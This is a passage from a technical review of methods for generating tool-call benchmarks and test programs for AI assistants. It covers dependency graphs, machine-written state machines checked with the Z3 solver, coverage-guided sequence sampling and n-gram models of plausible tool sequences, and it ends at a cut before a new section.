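Suppose the language model gave a link a score of 0.8. The estimate of how often the link works starts as Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 0.65. Two type mismatches change it to Beta(2.6, 4.4). The probability that the link works more than half the time is now about 23%, so EDGE removes the link. Two rate-limit errors would instead change the estimate to Beta(2.6, 1.6), and EDGE would keep the link.

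EDGE removed 10,174 links in this way. The execution success rate was 50.2% for the provisional graph, 62.7% for the links that remained and 14.8% for those removed. If every tested link counts equally, these rates imply that EDGE removed about a quarter of them. The 50.2% rate means that a language model's judgment from the documentation was right only about half the time, although the low threshold of 0.3 also let in links that the model had rated as weak.

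A link that stays in the graph may not work. Of the remaining links that EDGE had tested, 27.7% had never succeeded, mostly because it had tried them only a few times. Execution also can't find missed links, since EDGE runs only those that got past the shortlist and the language model.

*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the graph to guide exploration. A language model judged pairs among 993 live MCP tools and proposed about 83,000 links, roughly 8% of all ordered pairs. Another language model then explored the real tools, starting with one, receiving a random selection of likely successors, and deciding which to call and with what values. It could also make several calls in parallel or combine earlier results. Because every recorded call was run, a false link wasted some effort but didn't put an invented result into the data. In a pilot without the graph, successive calls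 were so unrelated that nearly every task was reduced to a single lookup.

Firefly works on this scale partly because it avoids stateful servers. Lu and colleagues kept 240 of the about 900 servers that offered any tools. They required, among other things, that a server need no login and keep no state between calls. This rules out sequences that create, change and delete records, where a state machine helps most.

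### One record, thousands or none

When an edge connects one tool to another, the first call may return a long list rather than a single value, and the generator has to decide which entries to use. In 81.2% of the multi-step sequences that Kim and colleagues generated, at least one step used the output of a call that returned several records. The median number of records at such a step was 27, and the maximum was 224,958.

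EDGE counts the distinct values in the field that it wants to pass on:

- With one value, it makes one further call.
- With two to five values, it makes a further call for each.
- With more than five, it first inserts a selection step that leaves at most five. It might take the largest number, the dates after a certain day or the most frequent entry.

If one call returns a list of 3,000 companies, the whole list can't go into the next call, so the request has to say which company to select, such as the one with the highest revenue.

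None of these cases covers an empty result, which leaves nothing to pass to the next call. EDGE mostly tries to prevent this, by asking the language model for input values that are likely to return data. If the last call in a chain returns nothing, the recorded answer is that no data match the condition.

### Tools built to fit

Khandelwal and colleagues invent the tools, so they don't have to guess which calls fit together. Their system, ToolWeave, has a language model create a few basic tools for a domain, such as equipment maintenance, and then add more using Wikipedia and Wikidata. It then gives the tools more detailed parameters and finally adds explicit linking identifiers such as `technician_id` and `equipment_id`. An output called `technician_id` and an input of the same name therefore refer to the same thing by design. The links in FuncBenchGen, a test generator, also hold by construction.

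Khandelwal and colleagues compared ToolWeave's conversations with those from ToolFlow and ToolDial, two earlier generators that link tools by similarity. In 40.7% of ToolWeave's turns, a later call used the output of an earlier call in the same turn. This never happened in the other two datasets, although their graphs connected the tools. ToolWeave also plans where each parameter comes from, which probably explains part of the difference.

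ToolWeave can also work with real APIs. Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.8% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard after training on conversations with invented tools, and 37.4% after training on conversations with real ones. Averaged over three other test sets, it scored slightly higher after training on conversations with real tools, at 57.4% compared with 56.6%. The invented tools' cleaner links therefore gave this model no consistent advantage. A more basic limitation for test generation is that the invented tools don't run, and a language model writes their replies. Their links are correct by design, but they don't show whether calls to an existing service fit together.

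### When a successful run makes no sense

The restaurant booking with a hotel's identifier shows that a false edge can pass an execution test. Lee and colleagues chose human labelling partly for this reason. They also point out that a failed run doesn't prove that two tools are incompatible, since an API may have shut down or refused access.

A run may also succeed without using the link. *GRADE* (2026) points out that a trace records the order of the steps but not what each step relied on. Comparing values is only partly reliable, because the same value can appear twice by coincidence. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) counts a match only if the value first became available through the earlier call and the later call had no other source for it. Values the user had already supplied don't count, nor do common ones such as dates or status codes.

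Kim and colleagues found several faulty requests in their own data, including one that fails this test. It asks for the public sports facilities in Gimpo City where people can play baseball, then for the municipality in their addresses, and then for the number of golf courses in that municipality. Both calls run, and the output of the first fits the input of the second. But the request already names the municipality, Gimpo, so a model can skip the first call. Kim and colleagues use language models to remove such requests, as well as "decorative chains", whose intermediate calls have no effect on the answer. A small model solved 30.9% of benchmark tasks at the first attempt when trained on data filtered for these and other faults, compared with 24.2% without the filters.

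A combination of calls can pass all these checks and still be one that nobody would use. Lee and colleagues describe a password-reset tool that needs the user's email address. A search of the user's friends returns email addresses that match in type, meaning and format. The developers rejected the link as unnatural because people reset their own passwords, not their friends'.

No error message reveals this kind of problem, so the generators rely on judgment. ToolWeave has a language model write a goal for each chain and score how well the goal and chain fit. In Firefly, a language model rates how realistic each task is and checks other requirements, such as having exactly one correct answer. Of 9,275 candidate tasks, all based on calls that had run on real servers, 5,144 passed.

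## Can a language model write the state machine?

Someone has to write each API's state machine for StateGen by hand, although Huang and colleagues call the framework automated. Its core is about 7,800 lines of Python and handles 17 calls from three APIs. Huang and colleagues don't say how much of that code describes the APIs themselves, so it is hard to estimate how much work adding a fourth would take. They suggest that a language model could eventually read the documentation and produce the states and transitions.

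A model can already produce a state machine in the right format with little effort. Fainman and colleagues use two model calls per API. The first identifies the system's states from a task description, the tools' schemas and some examples, and the second adds each tool's guard and effects. It is harder to check the result when there is no correct version to compare it with.

### Two descriptions of the same rules

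Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a language model describe the same rules in two separate ways and then search for contradictions. They want to test whether an assistant follows an organisation's written procedures, so they start from a manual as well as the tools' schemas. GPT-5.4 did all the writing, in these steps:

1. The system divides the manual into passages and samples two to four of them, favouring passages that earlier tests have rarely used.
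2. The model selects the relevant tools and writes four scenarios. Each consists of a request and a set of starting values, such as whether an item is in stock.
3. For each scenario, the model writes checks, which list calls that a trace must or must not contain and constrain their order.
4. Separately, the model writes a state machine for the same passages. It declares variables and gives each tool's preconditions (its guard) and effects. A variable that an effect doesn't mention keeps its value.
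5. A solver searches for traces on which the checks and the state machine disagree, and the model repairs one or the other.

The state machines are small because each covers only the sampled passages. One has a single variable, for the status of a booking, and a single transition, `book_travel`, with no precondition. The model writes each state machine in a restricted language, which ordinary code translates into logical formulas. If the model invents a tool name or uses the wrong argument type, this code rejects the output and returns an error message, and the model tries again.

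### Searching for a disagreement

The comparison uses Z3, the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver that also checks NNSmith's constraints. Here the unknowns are the calls in a trace and their arguments, and Z3 returns a trace that satisfies the constraints if one exists. Anand and colleagues limited traces to 16 calls because proving that no such trace exists takes much longer as the limit rises.

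In their example, an employee has asked for a monitor that is in stock. An early set of checks required calls to `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker`, but in no particular order. The state machine allowed a picker to be assigned only after an inventory check.

The forward query looks for a trace that satisfies the checks but breaks the state machine:

*C* ∧ *E* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*P*.

∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *C* stands for the checks, *P* and *E* for the preconditions and effects of the tools that the checks mention, and *B* for the rules of all other tools. Z3's solution must also match the scenario's starting values. Negating only *P* confines the violation to the preconditions of tools that matter in the scenario. Negating the whole state machine would be simpler, but Z3 could then satisfy the formula with an irrelevant violation.

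For the monitor, Z3 returned this trace:

```
assign_warehouse_picker(HWM2741, 1)
check_inventory("Dell UltraSharp U2723QE")
```

Both required calls occur, so the trace passes the checks, but the assignment violates its precondition. Z3 can't determine whether the checks are too weak or the state machine is too strict, so a language model has to decide. It first considers whether a single fault in the state machine explains the conflicts in several scenarios, then examines each scenario's checks. Here it added a check requiring `check_inventory` to come before `assign_warehouse_picker`.

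As printed in the paper, the new check requires only that at least one picker assignment follow an inventory check. A trace that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and assigns a picker again would still pass, so excluding it would take another repair. The language for writing checks also has a conditional form that applies to every assignment, which would exclude both traces at once.

The backward query examines one check at a time to find out whether it is too strict. It looks for a trace that follows the state machine and satisfies all the other checks but fails this one:

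*W* ∧ *C*₋ⱼ ∧ ¬*c*ⱼ.

*W* is the whole state machine, *c*ⱼ is the check under examination, and *C*₋ⱼ is the set of all other checks. Suppose the model had also added a check that forbids any inventory check after the assignment. Z3 could then return a trace that checks the inventory, assigns the picker, and checks the inventory again. Only the added check rejects this trace, so a language model has to decide whether the manual justifies that check.

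This query misses some overly strict checks because they come in pairs. A few medical scenarios allowed only one call to `run_mineral_test`, although the manual has no clear rule requiring this. Such a limit takes two checks, one forbidding the call before another call to the same tool and one forbidding it afterwards. A trace with two calls fails both checks, so when the query negates one, the other still excludes the trace and Z3 flags neither.

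### What survived

The model had up to five rounds to repair each case. Of 703 cases, 373 passed the forward search and 297 passed both searches. Anand and colleagues read those 297 and kept 285.

| Domain | Generated | Passed forward search | Passed both | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office purchases and travel | 166 | 82 | 65 | 63 | 38% |
| Doctor's job in a video game | 162 | 76 | 53 | 47 | 29% |
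| Airline cabin safety | 164 | 71 | 43 | 43 | 26% |
| Online shop | 75 | 59 | 47 | 44 | 59% |
| Airline bookings | 80 | 49 | 57 | 57 | 71% |
| Telecom support | 56 | 36 | 32 | 31 | 55% |

The number of airline-booking cases rises from 49 to 57 between the two searches, which filtering alone couldn't cause. Perhaps repairs during the backward stage rescued some cases.

The shop, booking and telecom domains come from τ²-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service assistants. Anand and colleagues kept 63% of the cases in these domains and 31% in the others. The τ²-bench manuals may be easier to formalise because they were written for software assistants, or GPT-5.4 may have seen them in training. Weaker models did much worse. In one run with Qwen3.6, an open model with 36 billion parameters, 11 of 48 scenarios passed within 13 rounds.

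The pipeline can pass unresolved cases to a human reviewer, but Anand and colleagues discarded them for this benchmark. They observed that such conflicts arise mainly where the manual is ambiguous. The surviving tests therefore probably over-represent the manual's clearer passages.

Reading the 297 validated cases revealed problems that no solver would find. Some checks required an exact delivery address, so "London, United Kingdom" would fail if the check had "London, UK". Some airline checks required city names in a booking call, although the tool takes airport codes. Anand and colleagues propose having the solver find a trace that satisfies both descriptions, then running it to expose such errors. StateGen already runs every reference program for its oracle.

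They found no case in which the model had invented the same thing in both descriptions. But both descriptions come from the same model and the same passages, so they can easily share an omission, which comparing them would hardly reveal. In one scenario, a patient with diabetes needed food high in glucose. The sampled passage mentioned cookies as an example, and the resulting check accepted only cookies. The manual listed suitable foods elsewhere, including cake and yogurt, but the sample didn't include that list.

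In another validated case, about a laptop that is in stock, the state machine declares a variable for whether the inventory has been checked, but none of the listed transitions uses it. The checks don't require an inventory check either. The state machine and the checks therefore agree, but both omit the rule from the monitor example. In another of the paper's cases, the manual prescribes anti-radiation medication for a patient with a faint glow, but the printed check requires the assistant to give the medicine `bed_rest`. This may be a mistake in the paper's illustration, but if the benchmark contains the same check, an assistant that followed the manual would fail.

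Anand and colleagues state that MANTRA doesn't certify that a test complies with the original manual. It also can't find disagreements that arise only in traces longer than 16 calls, and it takes the tool schemas as given.

### What the assistants got wrong

Anand and colleagues ran six small models five times on each of the 285 tasks. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. None followed the procedures reliably. GPT-5.4-mini did best in the telecom domain, where it solved 56.8% of the tasks at the first attempt.

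Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% failed because the model never made a required call with the right arguments, and 20% because it made a forbidden call. Another 18% were ordering checks that failed because a call they refer to was missing. Only 2% failed solely because calls were in the wrong order. One skipped call can cause several checks to fail, so these percentages don't count separate mistakes. Some calls counted as missing may have been made with a slightly different but acceptable argument.

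The models mostly skipped lookups. For example, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and left it alone. It passed all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order, immediately tried to modify it, and failed every time.

### How accurate are machine-written state machines?

MANTRA's yield doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 wrote a correct state machine, because a conflict may come from the checks. Software-modelling researchers have measured accuracy directly by comparing generated state machines with experts' solutions. Their exercises describe devices rather than APIs, but the models have to extract the same things from a text: states, transitions, guards and actions (what the system does during a transition or in a state).

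*LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine exercises from a university course, such as modelling a dishwasher or a chess clock. The experts' solutions contained 508 elements. In one condition, the model wrote the state machine in a single pass. In the other, it also reviewed its draft against a list of six common errors. Two people graded every element, giving half marks for partly correct ones.

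Precision, the share of generated elements that were right, was 0.91 with a single pass and 0.96 with the review. Recall, the share of the experts' elements that the model found, was lower:

| Element | Recall, single pass | Recall, with review |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Transitions | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Guards | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Actions | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| All elements | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.775 to 0.898. The comparison isn't quite even, because the single-pass figures cover seven exercises, while the others cover nine and used more worked examples in the prompt. With the same number of examples, the review still raised the score to 0.884, so it accounts for most of the gain.

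The model invented only two elements across all the reviewed state machines. Its main fault was omitting elements, especially guards and actions, which descriptions often only imply. A list of common errors helps with this, but about a quarter of the guards and actions were still missing or received only half credit.

Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to replace the human graders with three models, which were given the experts' solution. They measured agreement between the models' marks and the human ones with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.69. The models often gave no marks where people had given half. A model can therefore help with grading, but this setup needs an expert's solution, which a developer with an unmodelled API doesn't have.

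Older models scored much lower. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight similar exercises. With a single prompt, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.23 for guards and 0.00 for actions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.56 and 0.16. The grading was stricter, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but guards and actions were weak points for all three models. Dividing the work into steps raised GPT-4o's overall score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Today's models are stronger than any of these and would probably leave out less.

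Even when a text describes every transition explicitly, a small error rate per transition can leave errors in many of the machines. In *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026) generated random state machines and described each transition in a separate sentence. GPT-4o, also an older model, only had to convert the sentences into a table. For machines with ten states and 50 transitions, it made an average of 1.1 errors per machine, or about one per 45 transitions, and 9 of the 30 machines contained at least one error.

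Nguena Timo and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to repair its mistakes. When they listed the wrong and missing transitions, it corrected all nine machines. In another experiment, they gave it input sequences with the outputs a correct machine would produce, and it repaired none of the seven machines. The second experiment is closer to API testing, where a failed run shows only the inputs and outputs, and the model has to work out which rule is wrong.

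*RealEmbedBench* (2026) analyses 50 failed attempts at state-machine tasks in embedded software. The most common fault, at 38%, was a mismatch with the project's API, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. A program can detect an invented call by comparing it with the tool list. Models also tested conditions in the wrong state, which this comparison can't detect.

### Generating the service as well

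In *WEFT*, an agent infers a state model, and the system builds a server to fit it. The agent works out which tools read or change the same data and defines a common database for them. For each tool, it writes a contract that specifies how the arguments relate to the database, what the tool reads and writes, and what it returns. The system uses these contracts to guide how it generates the server's code.

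When a test call fails, the system revises the database schema for a structural error, the contract for a wrong mapping, and the code for a runtime error. It produced 8,172 MCP servers with 64,755 tools this way, far more than anyone could model by hand.

Faults remained after these tests, so the system also uses failed tasks to find and fix them. When a model fails a task, one agent examines the calls and the stored data to decide whether the model, the server, the task or the grading program was at fault. Another agent revises the faulty part, and models try again. After three rounds on the same tasks, the share of tool calls that returned an error had fallen from 1.76% to 0.96%. These rates cover only the runs selected for training and include errors from which the model recovered. They are an imperfect measure of correctness, because a server that wrongly accepts invalid calls also returns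 fewer errors.

The grading programs needed a separate filter. A model attempted each of 5,000 generated tasks 16 times, and the grading program and a language-model judge scored the attempts independently. The two sets of scores correlated enough for 1,954 tasks, or 39%, to pass. The rest didn't necessarily have faulty grading programs, because correlation requires variation and a task that the model always solved or always failed couldn't pass.

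### Errors that crash and errors that stay hidden

A state machine that allows invalid call sequences produces programs that crash, while one that forbids valid sequences leaves out tests without causing an error. Both effects can be large in the simplified session service, which has 51 valid sequences of five calls.

Suppose a language model writes the state machine and leaves out the rule that a deletion removes the record. The state machine then also allows the 30 sequences that need a record after it has been deleted. If the generator samples all the allowed sequences evenly, more than a third of its programs will crash, but the generator can discard those programs.

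Suppose instead that the model misreads the documentation and writes a state machine that allows a creation only when no record exists. This state machine allows 8 sequences, and all of them run. The other 43 valid sequences, in which two or more records exist at some point, never become tests. The suite therefore can't test whether an assistant deletes the right record out of several.

An omission can make the state machine too permissive or too restrictive. A missing guard usually makes it too permissive. A missing transition removes valid programs, because the generator never uses that call in that state. If the effect of a deletion is missing, the generator may use records that no longer exist, and if the effect of a creation is missing, it won't generate calls that read the new record. The high precision that Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues measured is only partly reassuring for a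 test generator, because precision does not measure omissions.

Running a program reveals a missing guard only if the service enforces the rule. In one of MANTRA's medical cases, the manual prescribes bed rest when an inspection shows blue or grey skin, but the state machine requires only that the patient's identifier not be empty. The scenario's checks require an inspection first, so the test still enforces that step. But a generator that relied on this state machine could write a program that orders bed rest for any patient, and the tool might well accept it.

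A generator can find rules that are too strict by deliberately making some calls that the state machine forbids. In the session service, creating a second record would succeed and expose the false guard. MANTRA's forward query does something similar without a service, by looking for traces that the checks allow and the state machine forbids. It covers only the tools that the checks mention, because the rules for all other tools stay in force during the search. If GPT-5.4 has misread the manual in the same way both times, Z3 will find no disagreement, whereas a real service would still accept the second record.

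## How are call sequences chosen so that a small suite is varied?

A state machine usually allows far more sequences than a benchmark can use. The PyTorch and ElevenLabs parts of StateEval have six calls each, which can form 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of length five, but StateEval has only 40 tasks per API. A generator that picks randomly among the valid calls will also repeat itself. In the simplified session service, about 65% of random five-call traces contain a read directly after a creation, but only about 7% contain a read directly after a deletion, because that requires a second record.

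### Rare combinations first

StateGen keeps count of pair transitions. A pair transition links a call to the most recent earlier call that created or changed one of its inputs. At each step, StateGen lists the valid calls and chooses among them as follows:

1. If any of them would create a pair transition that has never occurred, StateGen picks the one that adds most to the coverage of pair transitions.
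2. Otherwise it draws a call *o* at random, with probability

*P*(*o*) ∝ 1 / (*ν*(*o*) + *ε*).

Here *ν*(*o*) is the number of times the call's pair transition has occurred so far, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three calls are valid and their pair transitions have occurred once, three times and six times. Their weights are 1, 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If StateGen picks the call with the rarest transition, that transition's count rises to 2, and the next draw among the same three transitions would have probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The counts therefore tend to even out, but common transitions can still be chosen.

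Huang and colleagues expect varied pair transitions to produce richer dependencies between calls, and therefore a more thorough test. Their pseudocode gives each candidate a single count, but does not specify how to combine counts when a call with several inputs has several producers.

### Energy in fuzzing

The rule comes from fuzzing, in which a tool tries to crash a program by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which path each input takes through the program's code. When an input takes a new path, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed and alters it to make more inputs. The number of inputs it makes from a seed is called the seed's energy.

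Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, observed that most inputs take the same few paths. After ten minutes of fuzzing one tool, 30% of the discovered paths had been taken by a single input each, while 10% had been taken by between 1,000 and 100,000. They therefore gave a seed *i* the energy

*p*(*i*) = min( (*α*(*i*)/*β*) × 2^*s*(*i*) / *f*(*i*), *M* ).

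*f*(*i*) is the number of inputs that have taken the seed's path, so seeds on frequently taken paths get less energy. *s*(*i*) is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen the seed, so energy doubles each time the seed is chosen. *α*(*i*) is the fuzzer's original estimate of how promising the seed is, *β* is a constant that keeps energy low at first, and *M* is the upper limit on energy.

One of their examples is a program that crashes only on the input "bad!". If a fuzzer alters one character at a time, it needs about 1,024 attempts to get each further letter right. A fuzzer that makes 65,536 inputs from every seed finds the crash after about 262,000 inputs. It needs only about 4,100 with a related schedule that starts with few inputs per seed, doubles that number over time, and skips seeds whose paths many inputs have already followed. On a set of real programs, the modified fuzzer exposed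 three vulnerabilities that the original missed in eight 24-hour runs. The later fuzzer AFL++ bases its schedules on this work.

StateGen keeps the division by frequency but drops the doubling. It also uses "energy" to mean something different, a weight for choosing the next call. Böhme and colleagues point out that a schedule changes how quickly a fuzzer finds new paths, but not which paths it could eventually find. This probably applies to StateGen too, where the state machine determines which combinations are possible and the sampling rule mainly affects how many of them appear in the first few dozen programs.

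### Pairs that are adjacent and pairs that share data

To measure variety, Huang and colleagues use adjacent transition coverage (ATC), the share of all ordered pairs of calls that occur one directly after the other. For a program with the calls *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, from an API with *M* different calls,

ATC = |{(*o*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ₊₁) : 1 ≤ *i* < *n*}| / *M*².

The vertical bars denote the number of distinct pairs in the set. For a suite, the set contains the pairs from all its programs. The Session Service has five modelled calls and therefore 25 ordered pairs, including each call followed by itself. The other two APIs have 36 pairs each.

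Adjacent pairs differ from the pair transitions that StateGen uses to choose calls. Take this trace:

```
a = create_session(title="cohort A")
b = create_session(title="cohort B")
delete_session(id=b.id)
r = get_session(id=a.id)
```

The sequence creates record A, creates record B, deletes B and then reads A. It contains three adjacent pairs: creation–creation, creation–deletion and deletion–read. If the state schema treats each record as a separate variable, the sequence contains two pair transitions. The deletion and the read are adjacent but share no data, because the deletion uses B's identifier and the read uses A's. The read does share data with the first call, which created A, although those two calls are not adjacent.

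### StateGen compared with chance and with GPT-4.1

Huang and colleagues compared StateGen with two other ways of generating programs. The first was a version of StateGen that still checked that each call was valid but did not favor rare pair transitions. The second was GPT-4.1, which received the documentation and the same limits on branches and number of calls. They queried the model repeatedly until they had 40 programs per API.

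StateGen's coverage rose fastest and ended highest. In the Session Service, it also covered adjacent pairs that the unguided version missed. GPT-4.1 had much lower coverage than either version.

Unguided sampling also covers most pairs fairly soon, which limits the advantage of guidance. If all 25 pairs in the Session Service were equally likely, ten straight-line traces of five calls would miss about five of them, and 40 traces would miss almost none. In reality some pairs are rare because few states allow them, and guidance should help most with these.

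ATC is also close to what StateGen optimises. A call often comes directly after the call that produced its input, so choosing calls that add new pair transitions will also produce many new adjacent pairs. Huang and colleagues chose ATC partly because they could calculate it from a program's text, even if the program didn't run. GPT-4.1 scored low even though ATC counted the pairs in its many programs that didn't run.

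But the GPT-4.1 baseline was weak, because Huang and colleagues deliberately used the model without any supporting design. Someone who wanted varied programs from a language model would at least show it the pairs it had already used and ask for different ones. The experiment therefore shows that repeated prompting produced repetitive programs, but it didn't test how well a language model could do with feedback.

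Huang and colleagues suggest that the repetition may come from bias in how language models choose among possible answers, and they cite research on this bias. In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of various things, such as hours of television per day. They then asked for the first number that came to mind. This number was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics (p = 0.033). They conclude that the model's answers drift from what is likely towards what is desirable.

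Their data also suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 fell back on a few small numbers whatever the question. For 32 of the 36 topics, the "first number" averaged between 2 and 6, even for calories in a day, where it was 3.7. The bias towards the ideal may still be real, because Sivaprasad and colleagues also found it for an invented hobby, where the prompt described which amounts were healthy. But none of these experiments involved programs. The habit of returning a stock answer is probably more relevant to GPT-4.1's repetitive programs than a preference for ideal values.

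### Learning which sequences look plausible

StateGen needs a state machine to determine which calls are possible. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, TASTE, that works without one. TASTE extends τ²-bench, the benchmark of customer-service assistants for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It first samples sequences of tool names, with no arguments or data. A language model then invents a customer, a request and database records that fit the sequence, and TASTE checks that the task is solvable.

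Because the records come later, a sequence can't fail for lack of a reservation to change. It can still make no sense, and most random sequences don't. TASTE therefore learns from a language model's verdicts which tools plausibly follow which. It uses an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts the next item from the few items before it. With *n* = 3, it estimates

*P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ₋₂, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

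the probability that the next tool is *t*ᵢ, given the last two.

Unlike an ordinary n-gram model, TASTE's contrastive model learns from bad examples as well as good ones. It keeps two counts for each triple of tools. *C*⁺(*t*ᵢ₋₂, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ), the number of times the triple occurred in an accepted sequence, raises the triple's probability. *C*⁻(*t*ᵢ₋₂, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ), the number of times the triple ended at a step that the judge identified as a problem, lowers it. A weight *λ*, set to 1, controls how strongly the bad examples count. A smoothing constant of 0.1 gives triples that have never occurred a small probability.

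The training works like this:

1. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, assesses the tool sequences of the existing benchmark, and TASTE enters them in the two sets of counts.
2. TASTE draws a length of at most 15 calls and samples a new sequence of that length, one tool at a time. It skips sequences it has seen before.
3. The judge receives the sequence and a description of the environment. It either accepts the sequence or lists the positions of the problematic calls.
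4. If the judge accepts, TASTE adds one to *C*⁺ for every triple in the sequence. If it rejects, TASTE adds one to *C*⁻ only for triples that end at a problematic call.
5. TASTE returns to step 2, until it has made 3,000 attempts.

For example, the judge might reject a sequence that looks up a customer, searches for a direct flight, and sends a compensation certificate, because nothing justifies the compensation. It would mark only the third call, so TASTE wouldn't penalise looking up a customer and then searching for a flight.

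TASTE also varies how closely it follows the counts. The temperature in attempt *k* is

*T*(*k*) = 1 + 2*e*^(−*k*/1500).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The temperature starts at 3, when the counts contain little information, and falls to about 1.3 by the end, so early choices are more exploratory.

### How much the training helped

In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences when every tool was equally likely, and 86.7% after training. A model that learned only from the existing benchmark's sequences reached 16.7%, so the training accounts for most of the improvement. Learning from bad examples raised the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points after 400 attempts and by 20 points after 800. In the fully trained model, using the bad examples during sampling added another 10 points.

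All three acceptance rates are multiples of one thirtieth (2, 5 and 26 out of 30), so each may be based on as few as 30 sequences. Even with samples that small, the rise from 6.7% to 86.7% would be convincing, but a difference of 10 points would be three sequences, which could easily be chance.

These rates also measure agreement with the judge whose verdicts were used to train the model. They show that an n-gram model can cheaply learn what this judge accepts. Keren and colleagues put the cost of sampling and selecting sequences at about $10 per domain.

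### Choosing representatives

TASTE draws 2,000 different sequences per domain from the trained model and selects as many as the original benchmark has tasks, 50 for the airline domain and 114 for each of the others. It selects them with K-medoids clustering, which groups similar sequences and takes the medoid of each group. The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members, so each group is represented by a real and fairly typical sequence.

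The distance between two sequences is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Inserting or deleting a call costs 1. The cost of replacing a call depends on how similar the two tools are:

| Replacement | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same type and same first word in the name | `search_direct_flight` by `search_onestop_flight` | 0.33 |
| Same type, different first word | `search_direct_flight` by `get_user_details` | 0.66 |
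| Different type | `search_direct_flight` by `update_reservation_flights` | 1 |

A tool's type is whether it reads or writes data. Two sequences that differ only in which kind of flight search they use have a distance of 0.33 and will probably end up in the same group. Keren and colleagues found that the usual edit distance, in which every replacement adds 1, produced groups that mixed requests with different purposes. The first word of a tool's name is a crude guide to its function, though. Changing a customer's flights and changing their baggage count as nearly equivalent because both tool names begin with "update".

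The judge then assesses each representative again. If it rejects one, TASTE moves to the next closest member of the group. If it rejects the whole group, TASTE draws new sequences and clusters again, keeping the representatives it has already accepted.

### How varied the new benchmark is

Keren and colleagues compared their new tasks with a corrected version of τ²-bench. In each cell below, the first number is for τ²-bench and the second is for the new tasks.

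| Domain | Average number of calls | Distinct sequences | Distinct adjacent pairs | Average distance between sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 2.8 → 11.4 | 30 → 50 | 20 → 133 | 3.8 → 8.4 |
| Shop (114 tasks) | 4.8 → 10.7 | 75 → 114 | 65 → 127 | 4.9 → 7.1 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 4.5 → 6.5 | 94 → 114 | 57 → 279 | 4.3 → 5.5 |

The airline has 14 tools, so 196 ordered pairs are possible. Adjacent transition coverage is the share of these pairs that appear as consecutive calls. It is about 10% for the earlier benchmark (20 pairs) and 68% for the new one (133 pairs).

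Much of this gain comes from longer sequences, which contain more pairs and can differ from each other at more positions, raising the average distance. The new airline sequences have about five times as many places where a pair can occur and 6.6 times as many distinct pairs. The shop sequences have about 2.5 times as many places but only twice as many distinct pairs. The telecom tasks are the best evidence that TASTE adds variety beyond length, because they have almost five times as many distinct pairs in only about 1.5 times as many places.

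Longer sequences make the instructions less natural. In one of the shop tasks, the sequence lists the product categories three times. In the generated instruction, the customer asks for the list a second time to be sure they haven't missed anything, and a third time because they supposedly closed it by accident. The customer also asks what three items at $45.50 would cost. A person might do any of these things, but together they look like excuses for a sequence that the generator had already chosen.

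### Asking a newer model for sequences

In November 2026, Keren and colleagues added a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They gave it the airline's policy, the tool definitions and the original benchmark's sequences, and had it write 100 sequences directly. They also drew 100 sequences of the same lengths from TASTE's trained model.

| Measure | GPT-6 Luna | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences out of 100 | 56 | 68 |
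| Average distance between sequences | 3.34 | 3.51 |
| Share of distinct runs of two to six tools | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Evenness of tool use (1 = perfectly even) | 0.904 | 0.865 |

GPT-6 Luna spread its calls more evenly over the tools but kept arranging them in the same ways. Counting how often each tool occurs would therefore have made it look like the more varied generator. The generators differed most clearly in their runs of tools, and about half of the runs in GPT-6 Luna's sequences were repeats.

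The sequences were probably short. TASTE's own airline benchmark, with 11 calls per sequence, has no duplicates and an average distance of 8.4. Short sequences leave less room for variety, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods differ on longer ones. The comparison was also a single run, and Keren and colleagues didn't assess whether the sequences were plausible. GPT-6 Luna's may have been more sensible on average, which would make some repetition acceptable.

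### Language models that receive the state machine

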